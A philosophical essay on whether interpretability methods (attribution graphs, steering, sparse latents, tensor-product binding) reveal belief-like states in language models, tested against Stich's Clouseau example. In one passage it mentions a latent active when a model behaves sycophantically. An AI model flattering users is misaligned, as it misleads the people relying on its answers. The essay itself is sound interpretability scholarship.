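Clark holds that people with the same belief need not share any internal state, but he still has to explain how one belief rather than another can cause an action. In a 1991 exchange with Stich, he proposed a counterfactual test, on which a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, gives the example of someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but she would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. By this test, only the belief about the crash caused her to dial, and nobody has to find a separate internal state for either belief to show this.

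Stich objects that this test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau uses his belief about the train, but not his belief about the hotel, to infer that the butler is lying. Without the train belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's counterfactual would then be false even though the train belief was the cause. Stich calls such a conclusion overdetermined, and he thinks such cases are common because people often have several beliefs that could lead them to the same conclusion.

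The table shows what goes wrong and what else an experimenter would need to know. It assumes that either belief alone is enough for the inference, and that if Clouseau lacked the belief he used, he would recall the other one.

| Beliefs Clouseau actually used | Remove the train belief and let him respond | Remove the train belief, hold the hotel belief as it was | Remove the hotel belief, hold the train belief as it was |
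|---|---|---|---|
| Train only | Same inference | No inference | Same inference |
| Hotel only | Same inference | Same inference | No inference |
| Both | Same inference | Same inference | Same inference |

Clark's test gives the same result in all three cases. The tests that hold the other belief fixed distinguish the cases, but they require removing one belief without changing how active the other is. Nobody can do this to a person, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought that a network like Network A had nothing separate to remove or hold fixed.

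*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers face the same problem as Clark. In a common experiment called activation patching, they run a model on "The manager", where the next word should be "is", and on "The managers", where it should be "are". They then rerun the first phrase with one component's activation copied from the second, and measure how far the prediction moves towards "are". If several components can each produce the right verb on their own, changing one of them may have little effect, and the researchers will miss a real cause.

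Sparse latents can help avoid this problem. Researchers can see which latents were active in the actual episode, set one to zero and hold others at their recorded values. Zero is also a natural setting for a latent, because most are zero on most inputs. Mueller notes that setting an ordinary neuron to zero is harder to justify.

### How an attribution graph works

Removing a latent shows whether it matters, but not how it acts on other latents. To trace these effects, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. Each graph maps how the latents active on one prompt lead to the model's next word.

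Language models consist mainly of attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each position. Researchers build a graph in six steps.

1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a component's output from its input, to do the work of the MLP layers. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
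2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, which gives a replacement model.
3. For the prompt they are studying, they add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at the values they had in the original model. On this prompt, the adjusted replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original.
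4. They calculate how much each active latent contributes to each later latent and to the output.
5. They remove the parts of the graph that matter least. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the behaviour explained by about 20%.
6. They label the remaining latents, group similar ones by hand, and test the result by changing activations in the original model.

The fourth step matters most for the 1990 argument. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contribution of latent *s* to a later latent *t* is simply

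*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. The contributions to *t* add up, and *t* becomes active if the total passes its threshold. A latent with an activation of zero contributes nothing, however strong its connections are. So the graph gives a definite answer to the question of which latents contributed, even though the network's weights serve many purposes at once. The answer is about what happened in the actual episode, so it doesn't depend on what a backup would have done.

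The contributions also allow finer distinctions than the three possibilities for Clouseau. Suppose a latent for "the butler is lying" has a threshold of 1. If the train and the hotel contribute 1.2 each, either alone is enough. If they contribute 0.6 each, both are necessary. If the train contributes 1.2 and the hotel 0.1, the hotel contributed but made no difference to the conclusion. Common sense has no settled description of this last case, even though the facts are clear.

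### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

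The graph contained both routes. Latents for Dallas, and to a lesser extent latents for "state", activated a group of latents for Texas. Latents for "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The two groups together promoted "Austin", partly through latents that promote that word. There was also a direct connection, which Lindsey and colleagues call a shortcut, from the Dallas latents to the ones that promote "Austin".

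To check that the original model worked this way, the researchers inhibited each group in turn by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their original activation. Inhibiting the Dallas latents made the Texas latents less active but hardly affected the capital-naming group. Inhibiting the "capital" latents made the capital-naming group less active but hardly affected the Texas latents. According to the figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the unaltered model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. With the Dallas latents inhibited, its leading answers were Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%, both capitals of other states.

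The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find latents for California. On the original Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas latents and activated the California ones. They repeated this with other places, including some that are not American states.

| Latents activated in place of Texas | Strength, as a multiple of their original activation | Leading answer | Probability |
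|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

This is good evidence that the Texas latents are an intermediate step towards the answer. The prompt mentioned Dallas every time, and changing only that step changed the capital the model named. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced the answer Constantinople.

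Both routes were active on the same prompt, so they resemble the case in which Clouseau uses both of his beliefs. But his beliefs are independent premises, while both routes start from Dallas, so inhibiting the Dallas latents disrupts both. The experiments also don't show how much the shortcut matters in normal use. Setting a latent to minus twice its original value, which no latent reaches naturally, blocks the route through Texas but also pushes the model away from Texas, and this push could cancel the shortcut's effect as well. The graph gives the shortcut a definite strength, but only in the replacement model.

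In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, a backup did take over. The model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Latents for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model began a line that would lead to "habit". This is close to Stich's example, except that the backup led to a different word, which made the change visible. If both sets of latents had promoted the same word, suppressing one set might not have changed the output.

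In the couplet, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and activated one for "green" at each position in turn. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, activating a latent for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder had missed some or because the model does not always plan.

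Two routes can also supply different parts of an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route carries the last digits and another the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the latents for a last digit of 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they inhibited the latents for 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected from the same reasoning (6 + 6 = 12). The routes are separate enough to disturb one at a time, but the researchers could not always predict the result.

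### Groups rather than single latents

The researchers did not rely on one latent to represent one thing in any of these cases. The Texas group contains several latents that respond to different contexts involving Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues grouped them because they played the same role on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no latent was active on all of them. Latents also tended to become less general as the transcoder grew, so the splitting problem affects claims about what latents cause as well as claims about what they mean.

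The need for groups does not by itself support eliminativism, because propositional modularity requires a part that acts as a unit, and such a part could consist of many latents. But the researchers form the groups by hand, and a group suited to one prompt may not suit another. They did choose the groups before measuring the effects of changing them, so they could not have picked groups to make the experiments succeed. The experiments therefore support the claim that something representing Texas caused the answer, but not that it was a single latent, or that the same group would play this role in every inference about Texas.

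### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Even the published cases show only a small part of what the model does. The question about Clouseau may therefore have a good answer in some episodes, but in most others nobody may be able to find one.

The replacement model is also an imperfect copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model on words that this model predicted correctly but without much confidence. Without error terms, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's half the time. The average normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for that transcoder and 21.7% for the one used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error terms make up the difference, but nobody can interpret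 them, and the graph shows no causes for them. In one representative graph, the researchers could trace 80% of the most important inputs to latents or words instead of error terms. A stricter score, which is higher when explanations are complete from prompt to output, was 0.61.

The replacement model can match the original's output but reach it in a different way. To check for this, the researchers compared the influence of one latent on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that they ranked the pairs of latents in the same order. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. So the graphs are more reliable about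 short steps than about the long chains that inferences usually involve.

Long chains raise another difficulty, because A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. Mueller's example is a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he did not survive because of the boulder. Mueller expects networks to contain many such chains, since each unit has many inputs and many routes connect units. Showing that the Dallas latents activate the Texas latents, and that the Texas latents promote "Austin", is therefore not enough to show that the Dallas latents led to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the effect of the Dallas latents on the answer itself.

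Keeping only the latents that affect the output can leave out the steps that explain how those latents became active. A previous study of the small model Pythia-70M found a latent that helps continue numbered lists, but the circuit included nothing that caused that latent to activate. Mueller treated the latent's activation as the effect to explain. He found earlier latents for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences, which together explained why the list latent became active.

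The most serious gap is that attention patterns are held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a latent that responds to text after "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The model seems to select the right option through attention, and the graph takes the attention patterns as given. Holding parts of the model fixed makes it possible to answer Stich, since it stops a backup from taking over. But if the model used attention to choose between two pieces of knowledge, holding attention fixed removes the choice that the experimenter wants to explain. Ameisen and colleagues suggest tracing attention to pairs of latents, one at each of the two positions involved, though the number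 of pairs grows very quickly.

Finally, an inactive latent can matter because it is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" latents are active by default, and latents for familiar people and things suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, it does so partly because the "can't answer" latents are off. Ordinary attribution graphs leave this out because they show only active latents. We explain people's actions in a similar way when we say that someone left her umbrella at home because she did not believe it would rain. So an inactive latent is not always causally irrelevant, though nothing suggests that Clouseau reached his conclusion because he was not thinking about the hotel.

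### Steering a model with a latent

Researchers can also test whether a latent has effects without drawing a graph, by activating it directly and seeing what the model writes. This is called steering. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge latent they had found in it. The model talked about the bridge whatever the subject and even identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod points out that such steering is rather artificial. Researchers usually have to activate a latent more strongly than any text would to get a noticeable effect, and this often makes the model's output incoherent.

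Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe how such steering works. The researcher computes the latents for the activation vector *x* and records the reconstruction error. She then sets the chosen latent to a value α, decodes the result and adds the error back. If the latent was originally at *z* and its dictionary direction is *d*, everything else cancels out, and the new activation vector is

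*x* + (α − *z*)*d*.

Steering therefore amounts to adding a single direction to the activations. If steering works, it shows that the direction has the expected effect in the network, but not that the dictionary has divided the activations correctly, because the other latents don't affect the result.

*AxBench* (2025) compared steering with simpler ways of getting a model to include a concept in its answers, and the simple methods did better. As Jørgensen and Hansen explain, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

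3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A model that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge constantly but ignored the question would therefore score zero. Prompting the model to include the concept worked much better than activating a latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that *AxBench* used badly chosen latents. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for latents that were active on most posts with a given tag and few other posts. They kept the 50 best matches that also seemed likely to affect the output, and chose a steering strength for each latent separately, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all. Steering Gemma 2 with these latents worked almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights,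 but still worse than prompting.

The comparison with prompting matters little to whether latents play a causal role. Developers train models to follow instructions, so it is no surprise that instructions work well, and a belief can cause an action without being the easiest way to bring it about. It matters more that Jørgensen and Hansen's latents had effects that matched their labels, even when the researchers selected them only by what activates them. Like the similar match that Bricken and colleagues found, this is evidence that some latents have the same meaning as detectors and as causes. But the result covers only a selected few latents and does not show how many of the others have effects that fit their labels.

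Steering is also weaker evidence than tracing that a single latent caused a particular inference, because it shows only what a latent can cause when a researcher activates it. In the Clouseau example, his belief about the hotel could have caused his inference, and the question was whether it actually did.

### Ramsey's dilemma

The experiments change activations in the original network, where a latent corresponds to a direction spread over many units, so they are relevant to an old dispute about whether anything can be both distributed and causally discrete. Forster and Saidel offered their 1994 network as an example. Ramsey replied that none of the network's features was really both.

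One could raise the same dilemma against sparse autoencoders. The latents are separate units, but they belong to the dictionary, which researchers designed to have separate units. The network contains the directions, which are distributed but overlap. If the latents are discrete only in the dictionary and the directions are not discrete, sparse autoencoders have not found discrete units in the network.

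The layer of two units that separated items A and B shows that the dilemma can be avoided. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for the hotel being closed, and (−0.8, 0.6) for the train being out of service. A unit in the next layer, which stands for the butler lying, has incoming weights of −0.2 and 1.4. If only the hotel item is active, the activations are (0.6, 0.8), and the unit receives −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1. If only the train item is active, it receives −0.2 × −0.8 + 1.4 × 0.6 = 1. Either item alone is enough for the conclusion, and each acts through both units and both weights.

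When the hotel item is active, the train item's strength is zero, even though the same units and connections carry both. Multiplying each item's strength by its effect on the unit gives a contribution of 1 from the hotel item and 0 from the train item. Attribution graphs use the same calculation, and it gives a definite answer even though the representation is fully distributed over the units.

Ramsey could object that the answer depends on describing the layer in terms of those two directions. It does, so it matters whether the directions are properties of the network or artifacts of the method. The experiments offer some evidence on this because they test directions by their effects. Inhibiting the "capital" latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the activations of many units but left the Texas latents largely unchanged. If distributed items could not act separately, we would expect such a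 large change to disturb the Texas latents too.

The dilemma is more serious when directions overlap. In the example, the directions are perpendicular, so the items don't interfere with each other. Suppose instead that three other items are active, that each overlaps with the train direction by 0.3, and that a later unit detects the train item when its input exceeds 0.5. One of these items alone would give the detector only 0.3, but all three would give it 0.9, and the network would proceed as though the train belief were in use when it was not. A unit is therefore discrete in this sense only to a degree, which depends on what else is active.

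Ramsey's dilemma therefore fails as a general claim about distributed networks, but it could still hold for particular items in particular episodes. For most purposes, a little interference should not count against discreteness. In the commonsense view, saying that Clouseau did not use his belief about the hotel means only that his conclusion did not rest on it. The belief may still have physically influenced his thinking.

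## From concepts to propositions and attitudes

In the two-unit layer that answered Ramsey's dilemma, one direction stood for the hotel being closed and the other for the train being out of service, but only because the example assigned them these propositions as meanings. The latents in the experiments mostly stand for concepts, such as Texas, rabbits or a last digit of 6. A person can believe a proposition about Texas but not Texas itself, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon asked for representations of propositions.

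*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. A concept, such as cat, election or Golden Gate Bridge, often corresponds to a thing in the world or a category of things. A proposition, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large, can be true or false, and on one standard view it is a structure composed of concepts. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing that it will rain, wanting it to rain, supposing for the sake of argument that it will, or having a credence (a subjective probability) of one in four that it will.

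Chalmers gives examples of what we miss if we don't identify propositions and attitudes. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a system, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If it represents the proposition that some group of people is unsuccessful, it could be treating that proposition as a fact or pursuing it as a goal.

The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore not a belief about the bridge. It is at most one constituent of a proposition, so it can't be true or false. Every belief about the bridge would also share it, so researchers who deleted it would expect to disturb everything the model knows about the bridge, whereas Henry forgot only one thing about his keys. Such a latent also wouldn't help explain Clouseau's inference. The butler's alibi mentions the village hotel, so a latent for that hotel would become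 active as soon as Clouseau heard the alibi, whether or not he then used his knowledge that the hotel was closed.

Chalmers similarly thinks that sparse autoencoders in general are better at revealing concepts than propositions. His long-term goal is what he calls thought logging, a running record of an AI system's attitudes, such as the goal of winning a chess game and a credence of 0.8 that a certain move will win it. Autoencoders suit this goal in that they produce features nobody had to specify in advance, but he does not find it obvious from published work that they encode attitudes such as goals and probabilities. Some latents may not even stand for concepts. One that is active when a model is being sycophantic could mark a trait of the model's behaviour, since a model can flatter without having the concept of flattery.

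He leaves several possibilities open. Some latents may represent whole propositions, although he rules out every proposition having its own latent. Some may mark attitudes. Researchers might also combine autoencoders with another method that detects when a model joins the concepts of Australia and heat into the thought that Australia is hot. A language model might learn to sort latents into concepts, propositions, attitudes and other kinds. How well these ideas work depends largely on how networks put concepts together.

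### Who bites whom

Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding the vectors for its concepts. "Dog bites man" becomes *dog* + *bites* + *man*, and "man bites dog" becomes *man* + *bites* + *dog*. The two sums are the same vector because order doesn't affect addition. Neither an autoencoder nor the network's later layers could recover who bit whom from that vector.

Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and it affects any subject in which arrangement matters. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and logic, where "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P". The usual definition of features does not solve the problem, because a weighted sum records only which features are present and how strongly.

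One remedy is to have separate features for the dog as biter and the dog as bitten. An autoencoder trained on such a network should then find two latents for each concept. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) explains why this is not enough. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would have the features John as agent, loving, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hating and Sally as patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary would have the same features. To separate the two beliefs, the network would need more specific features, such as being the agent who loves Mary, and it would soon need about as many features as there are sentences.

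Ten thousand nouns and a thousand verbs give 100 billion combinations of subject, verb and object. Even if each of its 34 million latents represented a different combination, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cover only about one in 3,000 of them. People believe only a tiny fraction of the propositions they can understand, so a network could conceivably have a separate latent for each of its most familiar beliefs, but it could not understand new sentences that way.

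### Matrices, tensor products and tags

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys other ways networks might bind concepts. One is to multiply each concept's vector by a matrix for its role and add the results. Suppose we leave out the verb and represent *dog* as (1, 0, 0, 0) and *man* as (0, 1, 0, 0). The biter's matrix leaves a vector unchanged, and the matrix for the one bitten moves the first two entries into the last two places. "Dog bites man" is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and "man bites dog" is (0, 1, 1, 0).

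An autoencoder trained on these vectors would probably find four latents, one for each animal in each role. In general, Wattenberg and Viégas expect *m* features and two roles to produce 2*m* latents, and they call the duplicates echo features. The dictionary would be the same if the network had learned every role-specific feature separately, but this network uses a single matrix to convert any concept from biter to bitten. The dictionary omits this matrix, which answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that only spelling connects a feature for Mary as subject with one for Mary as object.

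Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for it by checking whether one linear transformation pairs up a large number of redundant latents. The number has to be very large because, in a space of 2,304 dimensions, some matrix will perfectly fit almost any 2,304 pairs of directions, even unrelated ones. A convincing test would fit the matrix to some pairs and check whether it also works for others.

Smolensky's solution, from 1990, was the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another. Each item in a structure is a filler, each position is a role, and both have vectors. The network forms the product of each filler with its role and adds up the products:

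(*filler*₁ ⊗ *role*₁) + (*filler*₂ ⊗ *role*₂) + …

Suppose *dog* is (2, 1), *man* is (1, 3), the biter role is (0.6, 0.8) and the bitten role is (−0.8, 0.6). Each product of a concept and a role is a grid of four numbers.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| *dog* ⊗ *biter* | 1.2, 1.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| *man* ⊗ *bitten* | −0.8, 0.6 | −2.4, 1.8 |
| Sum, "dog bites man" | 0.4, 2.2 | −1.8, 2.6 |
| Sum, "man bites dog" | −1, 2 | 1, 3 |

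The dot product of each row with the biter role shows who did the biting in the first sentence. The top row gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2, and the bottom row gives 0.6 × −1.8 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 1. The result is (2, 1), which is *dog*. The same operation with the other role gives (1, 3), which is *man*.

Tensor products could fill a dictionary with latents for combinations of features. If fillers and roles are sums of features, every pairing of a filler feature with a role feature has its own direction, so a thousand of each would give up to a million possible latents. Wattenberg and Viégas think something like this may already be visible in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied, which has one latent for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in writing about poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. An autoencoder might also find features for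 "inspiring" and for "architecture" but miss their combination because it is too rare. Wattenberg and Viégas call such missing features dark matter.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can give each combination its own feature, but it can't build the combination from its parts. *PolySAE* (2026) proposes a decoder with extra terms for interactions between latents, so that "administrators" could be represented as a stem combined with a suffix instead of as a single feature.

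Networks might also bind concepts without putting them in the same vector. Earlier work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt suggests that two tokens in a language model count as bound when their vectors nearly match within a small subspace. The matching parts act as tags, and only the match matters, not the tags' particular values. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that these tags could be practically random from one text to the next. An autoencoder that reads one token at a time might find latents for Greg and for Italy but none that represents Greg living in Italy.

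Wattenberg and Viégas's last warning is about using latents to change behaviour. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one through a matrix *A*. If the direction *v* represents toxic content, *Av* now represents it too. A researcher who looks for the direction that best predicts toxic output might find *Av*, even though *v* has more influence on what the model writes next. Wattenberg and Viégas admit that all these arguments are conjectural and rest on idealised cases. Still, the arguments show why a network that represents propositions could yield a long list of interpretable latents that omits those propositions.

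### Constituent structure

Fodor and Pylyshyn would require more than telling the two sentences apart. They held that a thought must contain its parts, as the sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "Mary", and that the parts must affect what the system does. They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The "A" in "A and B" is part of the first node's label, not of the node itself, and the network would run the same way with any other labels.

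Similarly, labeling a latent "the hotel is closed" would not give it a part that stands for the hotel. Lacking such a part would not disqualify the latent as a belief under the five conditions, because the 1990 argument requires a separable state for each proposition but doesn't require that state to have parts. Constituent structure still matters because a limited stock of units can cover an unlimited range of propositions only if the units combine.

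Smolensky replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked what distributed representations can do. In the tensor product example, no single number represents the dog, but the sum contains a term for the dog in its role that later layers could extract. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed that a network might implement a symbolic system, but they believed it would then be of little interest as a rival theory of thought. Millière and Buckner (2026) summarise the dilemma in *The Philosophy of Language Models* by saying that networks either fail to explain why anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", or merely implement a classical architecture.

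A defender of belief can accept either side of that debate and still resist the 1990 argument. If the networks only implement a symbolic system, Ramsey and colleagues' own restrictions exclude them from the argument. If Smolensky is right that the networks do something new, they may still have recoverable parts. Only a network that has no such parts, or never uses them, would support the eliminativist.

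### How language models bind

McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether trained networks use tensor products without being designed to. They labeled the fillers and roles in each input and trained a second system, which could only build tensor products, to approximate the network's vectors. A final linear step let this system stretch and rotate its products to fit. They then replaced the original vectors with the approximations and checked whether the network's output changed.

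They report that the output changes little, if at all, in small networks that manipulate lists, and that they found the same kind of structure in seven large language models. They could also edit the structure. In a model given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object, and the model behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, since rearranging the parts changed the behaviour accordingly.

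Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Tensor products accounted for more than 60% of the variance in each of three language models and more than 90% in each of three models designed to represent whole texts. The fit alone does not show that the models build sentences from reusable parts, because a list of 159 separate role-specific directions (77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs) could fit these sentences at least as well.

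McCoy and colleagues ran a better test. They trained the imitation without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject, and it could still handle such sentences. A list of separate directions couldn't do this, because it would have no entry for the scientist as subject. The researchers had to specify the fillers and roles themselves, so they have shown that these structures describe the vectors well, but not that an unsupervised method would find them.

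When a text contains many bound pairs, language models seem to combine several methods to retrieve an item from one of them. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" followed by a question about who loves what. A model could find the answer by position (the second pair), by the word in the question (whatever goes with Ann), or by a pointer to the answer itself (pie). To distinguish these methods, they copied the model's internal state at the end of one text into its run on another.

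| | Pairs, in order | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Text that receives the state | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? |
| Text that supplies the state | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? |

If the copied state carries a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second pair. If it carries the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to pie, it should be "pie". Nine models showed evidence of all three mechanisms. With twenty pairs, position worked well for the first and last, but in one small model it explained only about 20% of the answers for pairs in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. A simplified model combining all three reached 95% agreement with the language models' predictions.

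So language models do represent who loves what, but not in one place or by one method. If Clouseau were such a model, "the hotel is closed" might be represented by a position, a name and a pointer that together lead to "closed". That arrangement would still be definite, and researchers could manipulate it, but no single latent would correspond to it.

Other results are less favourable. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found that in four language models, the similarity between sentence representations reflected syntax rather than whether the same person did the same thing to the same victim. They found little evidence of this information in any subset of hidden units, although some attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that each move information separately) captured it well. These results may conflict less with those of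 McCoy and colleagues than they appear to. "The dog bit the man" and "the man was bitten by the dog" have different grammatical subjects but express the same proposition, so a model could represent the subject clearly and the biter only weakly. However, beliefs are about propositions, and a method that captures only grammatical subjects does not capture propositions. If the relevant information is mainly in attention, attribution graphs that hold attention fixed will also omit it.

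### Latents that stand for more than a concept

A few latents seem to mean more than a single concept. Chalmers mentions one in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when code is unsafe. Its activity can naturally be read as the proposition that this code is unsafe, with the position of the activity determining which code is meant. Almost any latent allows such a reading. The Golden Gate Bridge latent could mean that this passage is about the bridge. Such propositions can be true or false, and a model can get them wrong, but they concern only the text the model is processing. By contrast, Henry's belief that his keys are in the refrigerator is useful because it concerns something he isn't looking at.

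A network could have a separate feature for every proposition if there were few propositions. Othello has 64 squares, each of which is black, white or empty, so 192 propositions are enough to describe any position. Researchers trained a network on records of Othello games and could use linear classifiers, a supervised method, to read these propositions from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a square as holding the other colour, the network produced moves that suited the altered board. But the board provides both the list of propositions and a fixed square for each, and ordinary language provides neither.

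The latents for familiar people and things that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are closer to attitudes. They suppress the "can't answer" latents, so they reflect something about the model's own position and affect what it does. However, they concern people and things, not propositions. A latent for familiarity with Michael Jordan would not show whether the model represents him as a basketball player or a tennis player. A model could also recognise a name but lack the requested fact, and end up guessing.

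The "can't answer" latents come closer to having a proposition as their object, namely that the model does not know the answer. But they might equally mark an intention to decline. A model trained to admit ignorance usually has both attitudes together, so the inputs that activate a latent won't show which one it marks. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases in which the model has reason to decline a question it can answer, or to guess at one it cannot.

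### Believing and mentioning

A latent for the whole proposition that the village hotel is closed would presumably be active when the model reads "The hotel is closed". It might also be active for "Is the hotel closed?", "Suppose the hotel is closed" and "The butler denied that the hotel is closed", which mention the proposition without asserting it. A dictionary can even have a latent for a proposition that the network classifies as false. Network A's dictionary with one latent for each of the sixteen training sentences had one for "Fish have fleas".

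The network might mark belief with a feature that is active only for propositions it accepts. That would bring back the binding problem. Suppose Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and supposes, for the sake of argument, that the butler is innocent. If the network adds a belief marker and a supposition marker to the representations of the two propositions, the sum is the same whichever proposition Clouseau believes. Each marker has to be bound to its proposition, just as "biter" has to be bound to the dog.

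Alternatively, there may be no marker. Many philosophers think a state counts as a belief or a desire because of how the system uses it. Roughly, as Chalmers puts it, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. On this view, a dictionary could be complete without a latent for believing, since the difference between believing and supposing a proposition would lie in what its representation causes. An attribution graph might show whether the representation leads to further conclusions and answers or only helps the model repeat the sentence.

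Millière and Buckner describe four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose for belief-like states. The states should track the truth, be consistent with one another, work the same way across topics, and affect the model's output. Consistency is the condition most likely to rule out a latent that only seems to represent belief. A latent that responds to plain, factual-sounding sentences would be active for many truths, but it would respond to both "The hotel is closed" and "The hotel is not closed." Classifiers trained to detect truth, a different method from sparse autoencoders, have done worse than chance on negated statements.

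Distinguishing belief from mention would take a further experiment. Researchers could present the same proposition as an assertion, a question, a supposition and a line in a story, and look for a latent that is active only when the model later relies on the proposition. They could then activate that latent when the proposition is presented as a supposition, and check whether the model still relies on it after the supposition has ended. If only the wording of the next sentence changed, the latent would track confident wording rather than belief.

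Beliefs can also be false, and Stich had asked when a network would count as misrepresenting something. Millière and Buckner offer a partial answer with an example from grammar. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. Researchers can test whether its internal state registers the subject as plural, and whether changing that state to singular corrects the verb. If both are true, there is good evidence that the model made the error because it misrepresented the subject. The test still needs a theory of what the state is supposed to represent. Millière and Buckner suggest that training can determine this, as evolution does for animals. The same test could apply to a latent for a belief about the hotel, if anyone found one.

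### Whether propositions are the right thing to look for

One objection to this search is that propositions may not be the natural units of a network's computation. Chalmers accepts that belief and desire may be crude categories, and he would extend propositional attitudes to include map-like states, such as a mouse's representation of the places around it. A map can be right or wrong without consisting of sentences. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which is a simple example of a map-like state.

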